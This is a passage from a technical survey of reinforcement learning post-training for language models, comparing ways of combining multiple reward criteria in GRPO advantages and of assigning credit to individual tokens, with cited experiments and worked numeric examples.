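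Normalising first also avoids a problem when criteria conflict. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that opposing scores can make the spread of the totals very small, so dividing by it magnifies noise. Suppose one response scores 0.20 and 0.80 on two criteria, and another scores 0.80 and 0.21. The totals are 1.00 and 1.01, and summing first turns the 0.01 gap into advantages of ±1. Normalising first gives both responses an advantage of zero. Scaling across the batch instead of within the group would also keep the update small.

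Ichihara and colleagues tested the method on translation and on an artificial choice problem with 50 options. In the choice problem, three scores measured nearly the same underlying value, with random errors of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. When the scores were summed first, the total mostly reflected the noise in the noisiest score, and normalising first found better options sooner. This set-up favours normalisation, because the score with the smallest spread was also the most accurate. If a judge makes errors of similar size on every criterion, a small spread is more likely to be mostly noise.

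The translation experiment is closer to a practical problem. One score measured accuracy and the other, which varied more, measured how easy the Japanese text was to read. When a small Llama model was trained by summing first, its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, preferred this model's translations to the untrained model's in 36% of cases, compared with 69% when the model was trained by normalising first. Normalising first also had the highest win rate in the other four combinations of model and language. In this experiment, small differences in the accuracy score reflected important differences in the translations.

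### How the two orders compare in training

The GDPO experiments covered tool calling, mathematics and coding, and used automatic checks for nearly all the scores. In tool calling, one score was 1 for the required format and 0 otherwise, and the other compared the tool calls with the correct ones on a scale from −3 to 3. Mathematics had two yes-or-no scores, one for a correct answer and one for a response within 4,000 tokens. Coding used the share of tests passed and a length score that counted only for fully correct programs. Some coding runs added a third score for whether the program ran without errors.

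The table gives simple averages over the benchmarks for each task. A rule violation is a response in the wrong format or over the length limit.

| Task and policy | Accuracy, sum first | Accuracy, normalise first | Rule violations, sum first | Rule violations, normalise first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% | 19.3% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | 39.2% | 40.9% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
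| Mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 51.8% | 55.0% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 70.6% | 70.9% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 68.3% | 68.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Coding, two scores, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 60.9% | 63.4% | 12.3% | 12.1% |
| Coding, three scores, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 61.9% | 62.0% | 15.5% | 12.1% |

Normalising each criterion before adding them did at least as well as normalising the sum in every comparison, though three of the seven gains in accuracy were well under a point. The largest gain was for the smallest maths model, whose accuracy began to fall after about 400 steps when its scores were summed first. Only the tool-calling results are averaged over several runs, five for each method.

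Normalising first lowers the rate of overlong maths answers because it gives length more relative weight when few responses are overlong. Nearly all responses met the length limit within about 100 steps. In a group of 16 with one overlong response and half the answers correct, the standard deviation is 0.24 for the length score and 0.5 for the correctness score, so normalising first roughly doubles the relative weight of length. The gain in accuracy is harder to explain by this extra weight on length.

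These comparisons also changed both the order of normalising and adding and the scope of the scaling, since GDPO scales advantages across the batch while the baseline scaled them within each group. Liu and colleagues tested summing first with no scaling on the 1.5-billion-parameter tool-calling model, which reached 29.3% accuracy and never learned the required format. A fairer control would sum first and then apply GDPO's batch-wide step, which would isolate the effect of normalising each criterion.

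Two later papers reran the comparison while testing methods of their own, and neither found a consistent advantage for either order. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-8B to give correct answers within 8,000 tokens. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 51.0% with summing first and 50.9% with GDPO. On a tool-use benchmark, it was 87.7% with summing first and 86.9% with GDPO. They describe GDPO as a gating method, so their version may also have withheld credit for length from incorrect answers. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained coding models of four sizes on seven program-checked scores. GDPO was within 0.2 points of summing first for the three smaller models and 1.6 points ahead for the largest.

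The best evidence with judge scores comes from image captioning. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on three graded scores: the share of a caption's statements that were correct, the share of a reference caption's content that it covered, and a judge's rating of the writing. Language models also did the checking for the first two scores. The untrained model scored 43.3 on DCScore, which measures correctness and completeness. Normalising the three scores before adding them raised this to 52.0, while adding them first lowered it to 38.0. Two other caption benchmarks showed the same pattern.

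That is a much larger effect than in the program-checked tasks, as expected if it comes from graded scores with unequal spreads. However, the summing-first run ended with captions about a quarter shorter than the untrained model's, while normalising first made them longer. A run without a length penalty also ended with short captions and a DCScore of 39.0. Both runs may have failed because the model learned to avoid mistakes by describing less. Repeated runs would show whether summing first reliably leads to this.

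In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models that generate several tokens at once, combining a correctness score of −1 or 1 with a measure of speed on a clearly different scale. They independently found that normalising each score before adding them produced fewer near-ties and steadier training.

### When a small gap is only a small gap

Suppose the judge also rates the style of responses A to D, and gives A 0.80 and the others 0.82. All three criteria have equal weight.

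| Response | Accuracy | Completeness | Style | Sum first | Normalise first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | +0.55 | −1.00 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.82 | +0.59 | +1.00 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.82 | +0.59 | +1.00 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.82 | −1.73 | −1.00 |

Summing first gives the style scores almost no influence. With normalising first, a style gap of 0.02 is enough to make the advantage of A, the only accurate response, negative. The normalised accuracy scores are +1.73 for A and −0.58 for the rest, and the normalised style scores are the same with opposite signs, so the two cancel and only completeness affects the advantage. A now has the same advantage as D, which is neither accurate nor complete, and training pushes the policy towards the two complete but inaccurate responses.

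*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs* relies on the small constant in each denominator to keep the normalisation stable when a score barely varies within a group. As with the overall standard deviation, the constant is too small to help much. If it were 0.0001, A's advantage would still be −0.98. If all four style scores were exactly equal, the style term would be zero and A's advantage would return to +0.73, so the update depends heavily on whether the judge gives a score of 0.80 or 0.82.

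This example is deliberately extreme. In another group, A might have the slightly better style, and over many groups random gaps would partly cancel, but a consistent tendency would not. If the judge slightly prefers the style of confident but inaccurate answers, normalising first gives that preference as much influence as accuracy.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes four failed attempts to train a search agent by normalising the scores before adding them. The basic version had five scores: the answer's overlap with the correct one, its support in the sources, the cost of searching, redundancy, and a penalty for unnecessary actions. A second version, which scored search strategy, was unstable and crashed. A third ran out of memory at about step 213 without having learned anything, and a fourth had learned nothing by about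 step 250. An earlier agent had learned from a single total in which behaviour counted only in proportion to correctness.

Verma blames correlated scores and a diluted correctness signal. The dilution is plausible, since with five equally weighted, uncorrelated scores, the correlation between correctness and the advantage is only $1/\sqrt5$, or about 0.45. However, correlated scores conflict only if one tends to fall as the other rises, as when good answers require more searching and searching lowers the cost score. Scores that rise together reinforce each other after normalisation.

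These runs are weak evidence against GDPO itself. They come from one author using one or a few GPUs, each version changed other things besides the normalisation, and Verma distinguishes this "group-decomposed" variant from NVIDIA's method. But they do show that normalising first can fail on a realistic task with several behavioural scores.

### Protecting the criterion that matters most

Several methods are meant to keep minor criteria from outweighing an important one. The table applies them to the three-criteria example, treating accuracy as the most important.

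| Method | A | B and C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum first | +0.55 | +0.59 | −1.73 |
| Normalise first | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Sum first, with other criteria counting only if accurate | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Priority-preserving aggregation | +1.19 | +0.20 | −1.58 |
| CorrGRPO | +0.24 | +0.26 | −0.75 |
| Rescaling within the group, without a gate | −0.30 | +0.90 | −1.51 |

The third row is an example of gating, where an easy criterion earns credit only if the response also meets a harder one. Liu and colleagues recommend it because changing the weights often fails. With their 7-billion-parameter maths model, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 hardly affected how many answers were too long, and the policy still satisfied the easy criterion first.

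With GDPO, counting the length score only for correct answers raised average accuracy from 68.9% to 70.3%, but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 4.9%. When the scores were summed before normalising, the same change left accuracy at 68.3% and raised the share of overlong answers from 0.9% to 10.7%.

A gate also discards information. In the example, B and C are complete and D is not, yet all three get −0.58. If no response in a group is accurate, the group provides no training signal. Programs checked the gate in the NVIDIA experiments, and gating would be riskier with a judge that makes mistakes. The GEAR experiments give another reason for caution, because removing all credit after a failed precondition did worse than a plain sum.

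Yuan and colleagues propose a softer rule, primary advantage policy optimisation (PAPO). They use the term "advantage priority inversion" for what happens to A when normalising first, where a secondary score reverses the sign that the primary one would give. PAPO normalises the primary and secondary scores separately to get $A_p$ and $A_s$. If these have the same sign, it adds them, with a weight $\alpha$ on the secondary one. If they conflict, the combined advantage is

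$$A_p\left[1 - \tanh\left(\frac{\alpha\,|A_s|}{|A_p|}\right)\right]$$

apart from a small constant in the denominator. The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1, so a conflicting secondary score can shrink the primary advantage but never reverse it. A final normalisation restores a mean of zero.

In the table, the secondary score is the sum of completeness and style, with $\alpha = 1$. A's advantage falls from 1.73 to 0.82 before the final step, but A is still well ahead at the end. B and C stay ahead of D, which they don't with a gate.

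PAPO raised Qwen3-8B's average maths accuracy from 53.4% to 59.9%, while summing first lowered it to 51.0%. PAPO also kept more answers within the length limit, 87.6% against 81.2%. The average is less precise than it looks, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems but counts as much as far larger sets. However, accuracy on the larger MATH benchmark also rose, from 84.4% to 89.8%. On tool use, PAPO reached 89.9%, against 87.7% for summing first, with the same number of tool calls.

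The rule preserves only the distinction between responses above and below average on the primary score. If all the responses are accurate, or none is, $A_p$ is zero and the secondary score alone determines the update. A style gap of 0.02 can then produce a full-size advantage. *LightningRL* addresses a similar problem by skipping prompts with no correct response, because speed would otherwise dominate the update.

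CorrGRPO leaves the summed scores alone and changes only the denominator:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sum_l r_{kl}} + \epsilon}$$

where $r_{kl}$ is the correlation between criteria $k$ and $l$ within the group, and $r_{kk}$ is 1 unless all scores on that criterion are equal. Hu and colleagues observe that the variance of a total contains the same sum with covariances in place of correlations, so criteria with large scores dominate it. Using correlations removes the effect of scale from the denominator.

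CorrGRPO doesn't rescale the individual criteria in the numerator. Within each group, its advantages are proportional to those from summing first, so it can't correct a criterion whose scores are too narrow to count. It changes how strongly each group counts. With a single criterion, the denominator is 1 and the method reduces to subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Its results therefore bear partly on whether to divide by the standard deviation at all.

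With CorrGRPO, average accuracy on four coding benchmarks was 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than with summing first, depending on model size, and higher than with GDPO at every size. On tool calling, CorrGRPO gained about 2.7 points over summing first with two models. However, if two criteria have a correlation of −1, the denominator in its formula falls to $\epsilon$ even when the totals differ. This happens in any group where every response meets exactly one of two criteria with unequal weights. The advantages then become enormous unless the trainer caps them.

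Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, normalise each criterion by stretching its scores within the group. Their example is a text-similarity measure that gives more than 0.9 both to a response with one mistake and to a response with ten. The lowest score in the group becomes 0 if it is below a threshold and 0.5 otherwise, and the highest becomes 1 if it is above the threshold and 0.5 otherwise. The other scores are scaled proportionally between these two. No response can therefore earn full credit on a criterion that the whole group fails.

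With a threshold of 0.5, A's style score of 0.80 becomes 0.5 and the others' 0.82 becomes 1. This widens the gap from 0.02 to 0.5 and makes A's advantage negative again. Yu and colleagues then apply a gate that reduces the whole reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partially meets two or more. If accuracy is essential, only A keeps its reward. But the gate uses the stretched scores, which can create new errors. Suppose the best response in a group scores 0.97 on two essential criteria and the lowest-scoring response gets 0.96 on both. Stretching turns each 0.96 into 0.5, so the lowest-scoring response is treated as only partially meeting both criteria and gets zero reward.

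In their experiments, a 30-billion-parameter vision-language model averaged 77.7% to 78.2% on 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4% to 77.4% when only the final answer earned a reward. The two set-ups differed in the rubric, the judge, the rescaling and the gate, so the gain can't be attributed to the rescaling.

### What a small spread means

The disagreement is about why a criterion's scores are close together, the same question raised earlier about rewards. The scores may be on a narrow scale that needs stretching, as with translation accuracy, or the responses may be about equally good, as with style in the example. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes GOPO, which goes further than either approach and keeps only the rank of each response's reward. Its rationale is that reward models learn from comparisons, so only the order of their scores is meaningful.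 Ranks can't distinguish a gap of 0.02 between rewards from a gap of 0.8.

Normalising before adding can amplify the judge's errors. Suppose true accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.30 in a group and true style one of 0.01, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 on both. Errors make up 5% of the variance of the advantages if the scores are added first, but 49% if they are normalised first, because the style scores are almost pure noise. The problem that Wang and colleagues found with dividing by a small overall spread then arises for each criterion separately. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* similarly found, in an offline setting, that equalising the judge's score gaps across criteria made its rankings less accurate.

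If the judge instead scores style on a narrow scale but just as reliably, with errors of only 0.0017, errors make up 3% of the variance in the style scores. Normalising first then gives real differences in style as much weight as differences in accuracy, while summing first gives style almost no influence. The same spread of about 0.01 can therefore justify either order, depending on how much of it is error.

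A compromise is to divide each criterion's scores by their typical spread over many prompts instead of their spread in one group. If style scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 across the training data, A's style contributes −0.15 to its advantage instead of −1.73. This corrects for a narrow scale without magnifying a trivial gap. It suits criteria that apply to every prompt, such as style or format, but a rubric written for one prompt has no scores from other prompts to use. For such a rubric, it is more practical to set a minimum for each $\sigma_k$. With a minimum of 0.05, the advantages in the example are +0.43, +0.52, +0.52 and −1.48.

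Scoring the same responses repeatedly, as proposed earlier for overall rewards, could also show which small differences on each criterion are mostly noise. Where a small difference persists, a reference judge would compare pairs of responses that are nearly equal on everything else and pick the better one overall. The criterion needs a wider scale if the judge usually picks the response with the slightly higher score, but if it shows no clear preference, the difference is real but unimportant.

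The same judge and rubrics would then be used to train policies in four ways: summing first with group scaling, summing first with batch scaling, normalising first with batch scaling, and normalising first with a minimum spread set to the judge's error. Each would have its own tuned learning rate and several runs, and the reference judge would score the results. If narrow scales are the main problem, both versions of normalising first should do best. If unimportant differences are the main problem, summing first with batch scaling should do best, because a minimum based on the judge's error doesn't filter out gaps that are reliable but trivial. If noise is the main problem, adding the minimum should recover most of what normalising first loses without it.

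## The case for one score for the whole response

However a trainer combines the criteria, each response ends up with a single advantage, which GRPO copies to every token. Averaged over many of the policy's responses, this gives each token the right credit, even though in any one response the filler gets the same advantage as the sentence that earned the reward. Several methods try to divide the credit within a response more finely.

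### Why the average update is right

Write $V_t$ for the expected final reward just before the policy chooses token $t$, and $Q_t$ for the expected reward just after. The difference $Q_t - V_t$ is the credit that a perfect critic would give the token. GRPO uses $R - b$ instead, where $b$ is the baseline, but the average update is the same:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_t - V_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

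Averaging $R$ over all the ways the response could continue gives $Q_t$. Replacing $b$ with $V_t$ doesn't change the average update, because neither depends on which token the policy picks. Shen and colleagues use the same argument to show that rewards earned before a token don't affect its average update.

Suppose the policy can start a sentence with "However" or "But", and the choice has no effect on the judge's score. GRPO makes "However" more likely when it appears in a good response and less likely when it appears in a bad one. Since $Q_t$ equals $V_t$ for either word, these changes average to zero.

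The result holds for any final reward, including a judge's rating, if the responses come from the current policy and every token has the same weight. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. The result guarantees only that the update raises the judge's average score. If the judge gives higher scores to a confident tone, the words that create that tone will get credit for it.

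### A response as a single action

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that training on human preferences doesn't require modelling partial responses. The reward model scores only finished text, and the policy's own choices are the only source of uncertainty between the prompt and the score. The whole response can therefore be treated as one action. Its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so this gives the same update as assigning the same advantage to every token.

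They compared this approach with methods that treat each token as an action, using two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and general dialogue. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's response to a reference response.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Token actions, learned baseline | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
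| Whole-response action, running-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Whole-response action, leave-one-out baseline, 4 samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison, and the whole-response method leads by 0.3 to 3 points. The method in the last row uses GRPO's baseline, apart from a constant factor, but it also had four responses per prompt. PPO's scores are harder to interpret because its dialogue responses with Llama averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 to 61 for the whole-response methods. This suggests that PPO was poorly tuned for this task.

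The more PPO was set to rely on its critic's predictions instead of the final reward, the lower the reward it reached. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute this to the policy's strong starting point. A pre-trained model puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates are less noisy than those of a policy that starts from random weights. Reducing the noise further therefore isn't worth the errors a critic introduces.

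These results support a single score when rewards come only at the end, the policy starts out competent and responses are short. A learned critic's estimates for partial responses didn't help, but none of the runs had accurate scores for the parts, so those could still be useful.

### What cancels within a group

Some of the averaging takes place inside each group. Let $f_i$ measure how strongly making response $i$ more likely would also promote some feature, such as a stock phrase, and let $\bar f$ be the group average. The group's net push on that feature is

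$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat A_i f_i = \sum_{i=1}^{G} (f_i - \bar f)\,\hat A_i$$

The two sums are equal because the advantages add up to zero. In the original example, A, B and C had advantages of +0.58 and D had −1.73. A greeting that all four responses share equally gets no net push, while a phrase found only in D gets the full −1.73.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, propose that this filtering gives GRPO a hidden form of token-level credit. They recorded every token's probability before and after individual training steps on maths problems. For nearly half the tokens, the probability moved in the opposite direction to the response's advantage. This pattern largely disappeared when they trained only on successful responses.

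Updating one token also changes the probability of similar tokens elsewhere in the batch. If the policy gave the same word probabilities $p_j$ and $p_k$ in two similar contexts, this effect is roughly proportional to $(1-p_j)(1-p_k)$. That is 0.64 if both probabilities are 0.2 but 0.0025 if both are 0.95, so the effect is mostly between words the policy was uncertain about. Cheng and colleagues tested this by leaving some tokens out of the update. When they left out uncertain copies of a word, its probability ended up lower in 75% of cases, compared with 50% when they left out random tokens.

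Cheng and colleagues also estimated how much each token helped by letting the policy finish the response many times with and without it. Tokens that training had made more likely were more valuable on average than those it had made less likely, in both successful and failed responses. This is good evidence that a single score can direct credit to useful tokens. However, the differences in success probability were small enough to be reported in thousandths.

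Cancellation also needs enough good and bad responses in the same update. The gap in value grew with the number of prompts per batch and responses per prompt, and it shrank or reversed when nearly all the rewards were the same. Many trainers split a large batch at random into several smaller updates, which can separate responses to the same prompt. Keeping those responses together raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 37.8% to 42.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose ordinary GRPO run had collapsed, and from 49.1% to 50.2% for Qwen3-4B-Base. All these experiments used right-or-wrong rewards, so they don't show how well cancellation works with a judge's graded and noisy scores.

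### Openings that several responses share

Cancellation is exact for tokens that responses share at the start. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) illustrates GRPO's coarse credit with two responses that share their first eight tokens and differ only in the last. The shared tokens get a positive advantage in one response and a negative advantage in the other. If these two responses make up the whole group, the shared tokens' contributions cancel and only the last token contributes to the update.

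When several responses share an opening, GRPO credits the opening according to their average reward, although the judge never scored it separately. Suppose A and D start with the same sentence. A has a reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.58, while D has a reward of 0 and an advantage of −1.73. The average advantage across the sentence's two copies is about −0.58, the same as for a response with a reward of 0.5, the average of A's and D's rewards.

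Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove this for every opening that any subset of a group shares. A process reward model scores the steps of a response instead of only its result. The theorem requires the openings to match token for token, all tokens to have equal weight, and the policy to be updated only once per batch. With further updates, clipping can upset the balance. Once a shared token's probability exceeds $1+\varepsilon$ times its probability under the snapshot, clipping stops A's upward push but leaves D's downward push in place.

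In training runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, only 12 of 6,700 groups of six responses had no shared opening. But a single shared token counts as an opening, and the method cannot compare the steps of two responses after they diverge. The share of tokens in common openings rose as training progressed and the responses became more alike. This source of step-level information is therefore weaker early in training, when the policy has most to learn.

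The estimates are also rough, because they may rest on only two or three continuations. They depend on what the policy currently does with an opening, so a promising first step gets a negative advantage if the policy usually goes wrong after it. Sullivan and Koller regard this as a flaw, which gets worse because every copy of the opening adds to the update against it, and they propose dividing by the number of copies. This makes the gradient biased, because the unbiased gradient weights an opening by how often the policy writes it.

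### What one score cannot distinguish

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, state the limitation as a theorem. If the only reward comes at the end and the trainer doesn't discount it for earlier tokens, then

$$\hat A_i(t) = R_i - \mu \quad \text{for every token } t \text{ in response } i$$

The theorem holds because the reward still to come is $R_i$ at every position and the whole group has the same baseline $\mu$, so nothing in the formula depends on $t$. Dividing by $\sigma$ doesn't change this. The theorem is about GRPO's estimate, but the true credits $Q_t - V_t$ can still differ from token to token.

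Suppose a judge marks down a ten-sentence answer because one sentence is false, and its advantage is −0.6. GRPO discourages all ten sentences equally. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, make the problem explicit by assuming that the advantage is a sum of contributions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ from the tokens. The update for token $t$ then splits into two parts:

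$$\hat A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_t = \underbrace{a_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_t}_{\text{its own contribution}} + \underbrace{\Big(\sum_{\tau \neq t} a_\tau\Big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_t}_{\text{all the other tokens' contributions}}$$

where $\pi_t$ is the probability the policy gave the token. The same split works for sentences. If each of the nine true sentences contributes +0.1 and the false one −1.5, the total is −0.6.

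| Sentence | Its own contribution | The other nine | Advantage used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each true sentence | +0.1 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| The false sentence | −1.5 | +0.9 | −0.6 |

The shared advantage penalises the true sentences, and it penalises the false one too little. *TACO* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that use tools, where a correct early step is penalised because a later tool call spoils the answer. A score given only to the final answer also changes the reasoning before it, since both share the same advantage.

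Li, Kang and colleagues go too far in calling the whole second part noise, because only the contributions that a sentence did nothing to cause are noise. If the second sentence of an answer introduces a false premise and the ninth draws a wrong conclusion from it, the second sentence is partly to blame for the error in the ninth.

### Why the noise grows with length

That noise doesn't bias the gradient. The true sentences will also appear in answers without the false one, and those answers score better, which raises the true sentences' probability. Over many answers, the effects from unrelated sentences average to zero.

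Mishra and colleagues do describe a bias that grows over the turns of a long interaction when each turn earns its own reward. GRPO's advantage then includes rewards from earlier turns and uses a baseline meant for the start of the interaction. But those rewards and the baseline are fixed before the policy acts in the current turn, so by the argument above, they distort individual advantages without changing the average gradient.

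An experiment by Li, Kang and colleagues is consistent with this. As a control, they multiplied each token's advantage by a random number between 0 and 1, which adds noise but leaves the average direction unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way had an average maths accuracy of 51.1%, against 51.3% with ordinary GRPO.

Learning from a single score takes more responses, especially when the responses are long. If sentences make independent contributions of equal variance, then 90% of the variance in the advantage a sentence receives comes from the other sentences in a ten-sentence response, and 99% in a hundred-sentence one. Suppose a certain kind of sentence contributes one standard deviation more than average. With normally distributed noise, the chance that its summed advantage is positive reaches 84% after 9 appearances in ten-sentence responses, but only after 99 appearances in hundred-sentence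 responses.

Theory gives a more general answer to how much is lost. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from total scores needs at most polynomially more data, as the number of steps grows, than learning from a score for each step. Their method finds step scores whose sums best match the recorded totals, much as one could work out the prices of groceries from enough different receipts. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the error in estimating a policy's average reward is at most proportional to

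$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{C/n}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of scored responses, and $C$ is the largest factor by which the policy takes any step more often than the policy that produced the data. If $C$ stays the same, responses ten times as long need up to 1,000 times as many samples for the same guarantee.

This result shows that total scores contain the necessary information, but GRPO doesn't fit step scores in this way and may use that information less efficiently. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of varied responses, while GRPO's policy generates its own data as it learns. For that setting, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that some problems that are easy with feedback at every step become much harder with only a final score. A good pre-trained policy reduces the difficulty by trying many sensible responses from the start.

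Finer credit helps only if its errors are smaller than the noise it removes. In *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage*, Teng, Bai and colleagues (2026) estimated the value of partial maths solutions by sampling eight continuations from each. For early tokens, the resulting advantages often had the wrong sign, and policies trained on them did worse than those trained with ordinary GRPO. Early choices usually change the chance of success only slightly. If a first sentence raises it from 50% to 55%, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard error of 18 percentage points, much larger than the five-point difference.

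### How length changes each token's weight

The arguments about unbiasedness, cancellation and shared openings depend on every token having the same weight. The original GRPO objective gives tokens in shorter responses more weight, because it averages over each response's length. With the same negative advantage, each token of a 100-token response is penalised four times as heavily as each token of a 400-token response.

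Unlike the noise from shared credit, this is a real bias. With the baseline held fixed, the average update no longer follows the average reward but the average of

$$\frac{R - b}{T}$$

where $T$ is the response's length. A response that scores 0.5 below the baseline counts as −0.005 if it has 100 tokens and −0.00125 if it has 400, so the policy can reduce the penalty by failing at greater length. For responses above the baseline, the incentive is the opposite, and shorter ones get more credit per token.

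Length averaging can also prevent the updates to shared text from cancelling. Suppose a 100-token response with an advantage of +1 and a 400-token response with an advantage of −1 share their first sentence. With equal token weights, the two updates to that sentence cancel. With length averaging, each of its tokens gets +0.01 from the short response and −0.0025 from the long one, so training makes the sentence more likely even though it made no difference to the result.

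Dr. GRPO, the variant that also drops the division by the standard deviation, corrects this by dividing by the same constant for every response instead of by each response's length. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes this as a remedy for length bias. A common alternative is to divide by the total number of tokens in the batch, which also gives all its tokens equal weight. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) uses it because averaging within each response fails to penalise long, low-quality passages and makes training unstable. With either correction, long responses contribute more of the noise, because a 400-token response has four times as many equally weighted tokens as a 100-token one. Averaging within each response is still in use, for instance in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026).

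Whether one score is enough for judge-graded text depends on how many responses it takes to separate good sentences from bad ones. Researchers could measure this by having a reference judge mark individual sentences in a set of responses as sound or faulty, and keeping those marks out of training. They would then train the policy with GRPO on increasing numbers of other responses to the same prompts, giving each response one overall score and weighting its tokens equally. If a single score works at a practical scale, the faulty sentences should become less likely relative to the sound ones within a few hundred responses per prompt, even in answers of 50 or 100 sentences. If this happens only in short answers, noise is the limiting factor, and separate scores for the parts would be worth the extra judging.

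## Dividing credit among the parts of a response

The case against uniform credit is strongest when the judge uses a rubric, because the judge assesses each criterion separately and the trainer then reduces those verdicts to one advantage. In *CoCA*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained on medical and scientific questions and found that at least one criterion pointed in the opposite direction to the overall advantage in 54.6% of medical responses and 50.4% of scientific ones. In those responses, GRPO discourages text that met a criterion or encourages text that failed one.

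These errors average out over many responses, but slowly when the responses are long. Most methods for dividing credit try to save samples by replacing the shared advantage with

$$\hat A_{i,t} = w_{i,t}\,\hat A_i$$

where the weights $w_{i,t}$ are positive and average 1 over the response. The information behind the weights can come from a model that marks the relevant parts, from new endings sampled at intermediate points, from a measurement of each token's influence, or from the policy's own uncertainty.

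### How weights can distort an update

Uniform credit gives no net push to a choice that doesn't affect the score, such as the earlier one between "However" and "But". Unequal weights keep this property if a token's weight depends only on the text before it, because every possible next word then has the same weight. They can lose it if the weight also depends on the word chosen and on whether the response did well. Suppose "However" has a weight of 1.5 in responses with an advantage of +1 and 0.5 in responses with an advantage of −1, and the two kinds of response are equally common. Training then pushes the word up by 0.5 on average, although it has no effect on quality.

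Positive weights also can't correct a wrong overall score. If the judge overrates a response, training still encourages every token in it, just by different amounts. Weights can't change an advantage of zero either, so a group whose responses all get the same score still provides no training signal.

### Marking the relevant parts

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a separate model to find the words that each criterion concerns. A strong language model first marks the relevant passages in sample responses. Some of these responses are made to break a requirement, either by having a language model change a good response as little as possible or by hiding the requirement from the model that writes the response. The separate model, which is smaller, then learns from the marks to give each token $t$ a relevance $p_{k,t}$ between 0 and 1 for criterion $k$.

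During GRPO training, the token's score on a criterion, $r_{k,t}$, is $+p_{k,t}$ if the response meets the criterion and $-p_{k,t}$ if it doesn't. The method normalises these scores over the tokens of the response, averages them over the $K$ criteria, and adds half the result to the usual advantage:

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \hat A_i + \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{r_{k,t} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{sd}(r_k)}$$

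If a ten-token response contains a forbidden word, and only that word is relevant to the single criterion, the scores are one −1 and nine zeros, which normalise to −3 and +0.33. Halving these gives −1.5 for the forbidden word and +0.17 for each of the other tokens. If the response had an advantage of +0.58, adding −1.5 would give the forbidden word −0.92. Because the method adds a term instead of multiplying by a weight, it can reverse the sign for individual tokens.

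The paper's experiments used three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions. Programs checked some requirements and DeepSeek-V3 judged the rest. The share of prompts with every requirement met was on average 2.5 percentage points higher than in the strongest uniform-credit runs, and the share of individual requirements met was 1.6 points higher. The marking model added 8.5% to GPU time.

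Poor-quality marks can cancel the benefit. On the IFBench benchmark, Qwen3-4B scored 33.0% with uniform credit and 34.7% with the full method, but only 31.0% when the marks came from a simpler annotation prompt. Random relevance scores cut its accuracy on the IFEval benchmark from 83.0% to 70.4%, below the untrained model's 83.4%.

Some failures can't be located in particular tokens. In one example, a response was required to begin with "My Answer:" but began with "Answer:", and its relevance scores collapsed throughout. A medical answer that leaves out a warning poses the same problem. Requirements about the whole text, such as writing in capitals, make every token equally relevant, so the token-level term vanishes.

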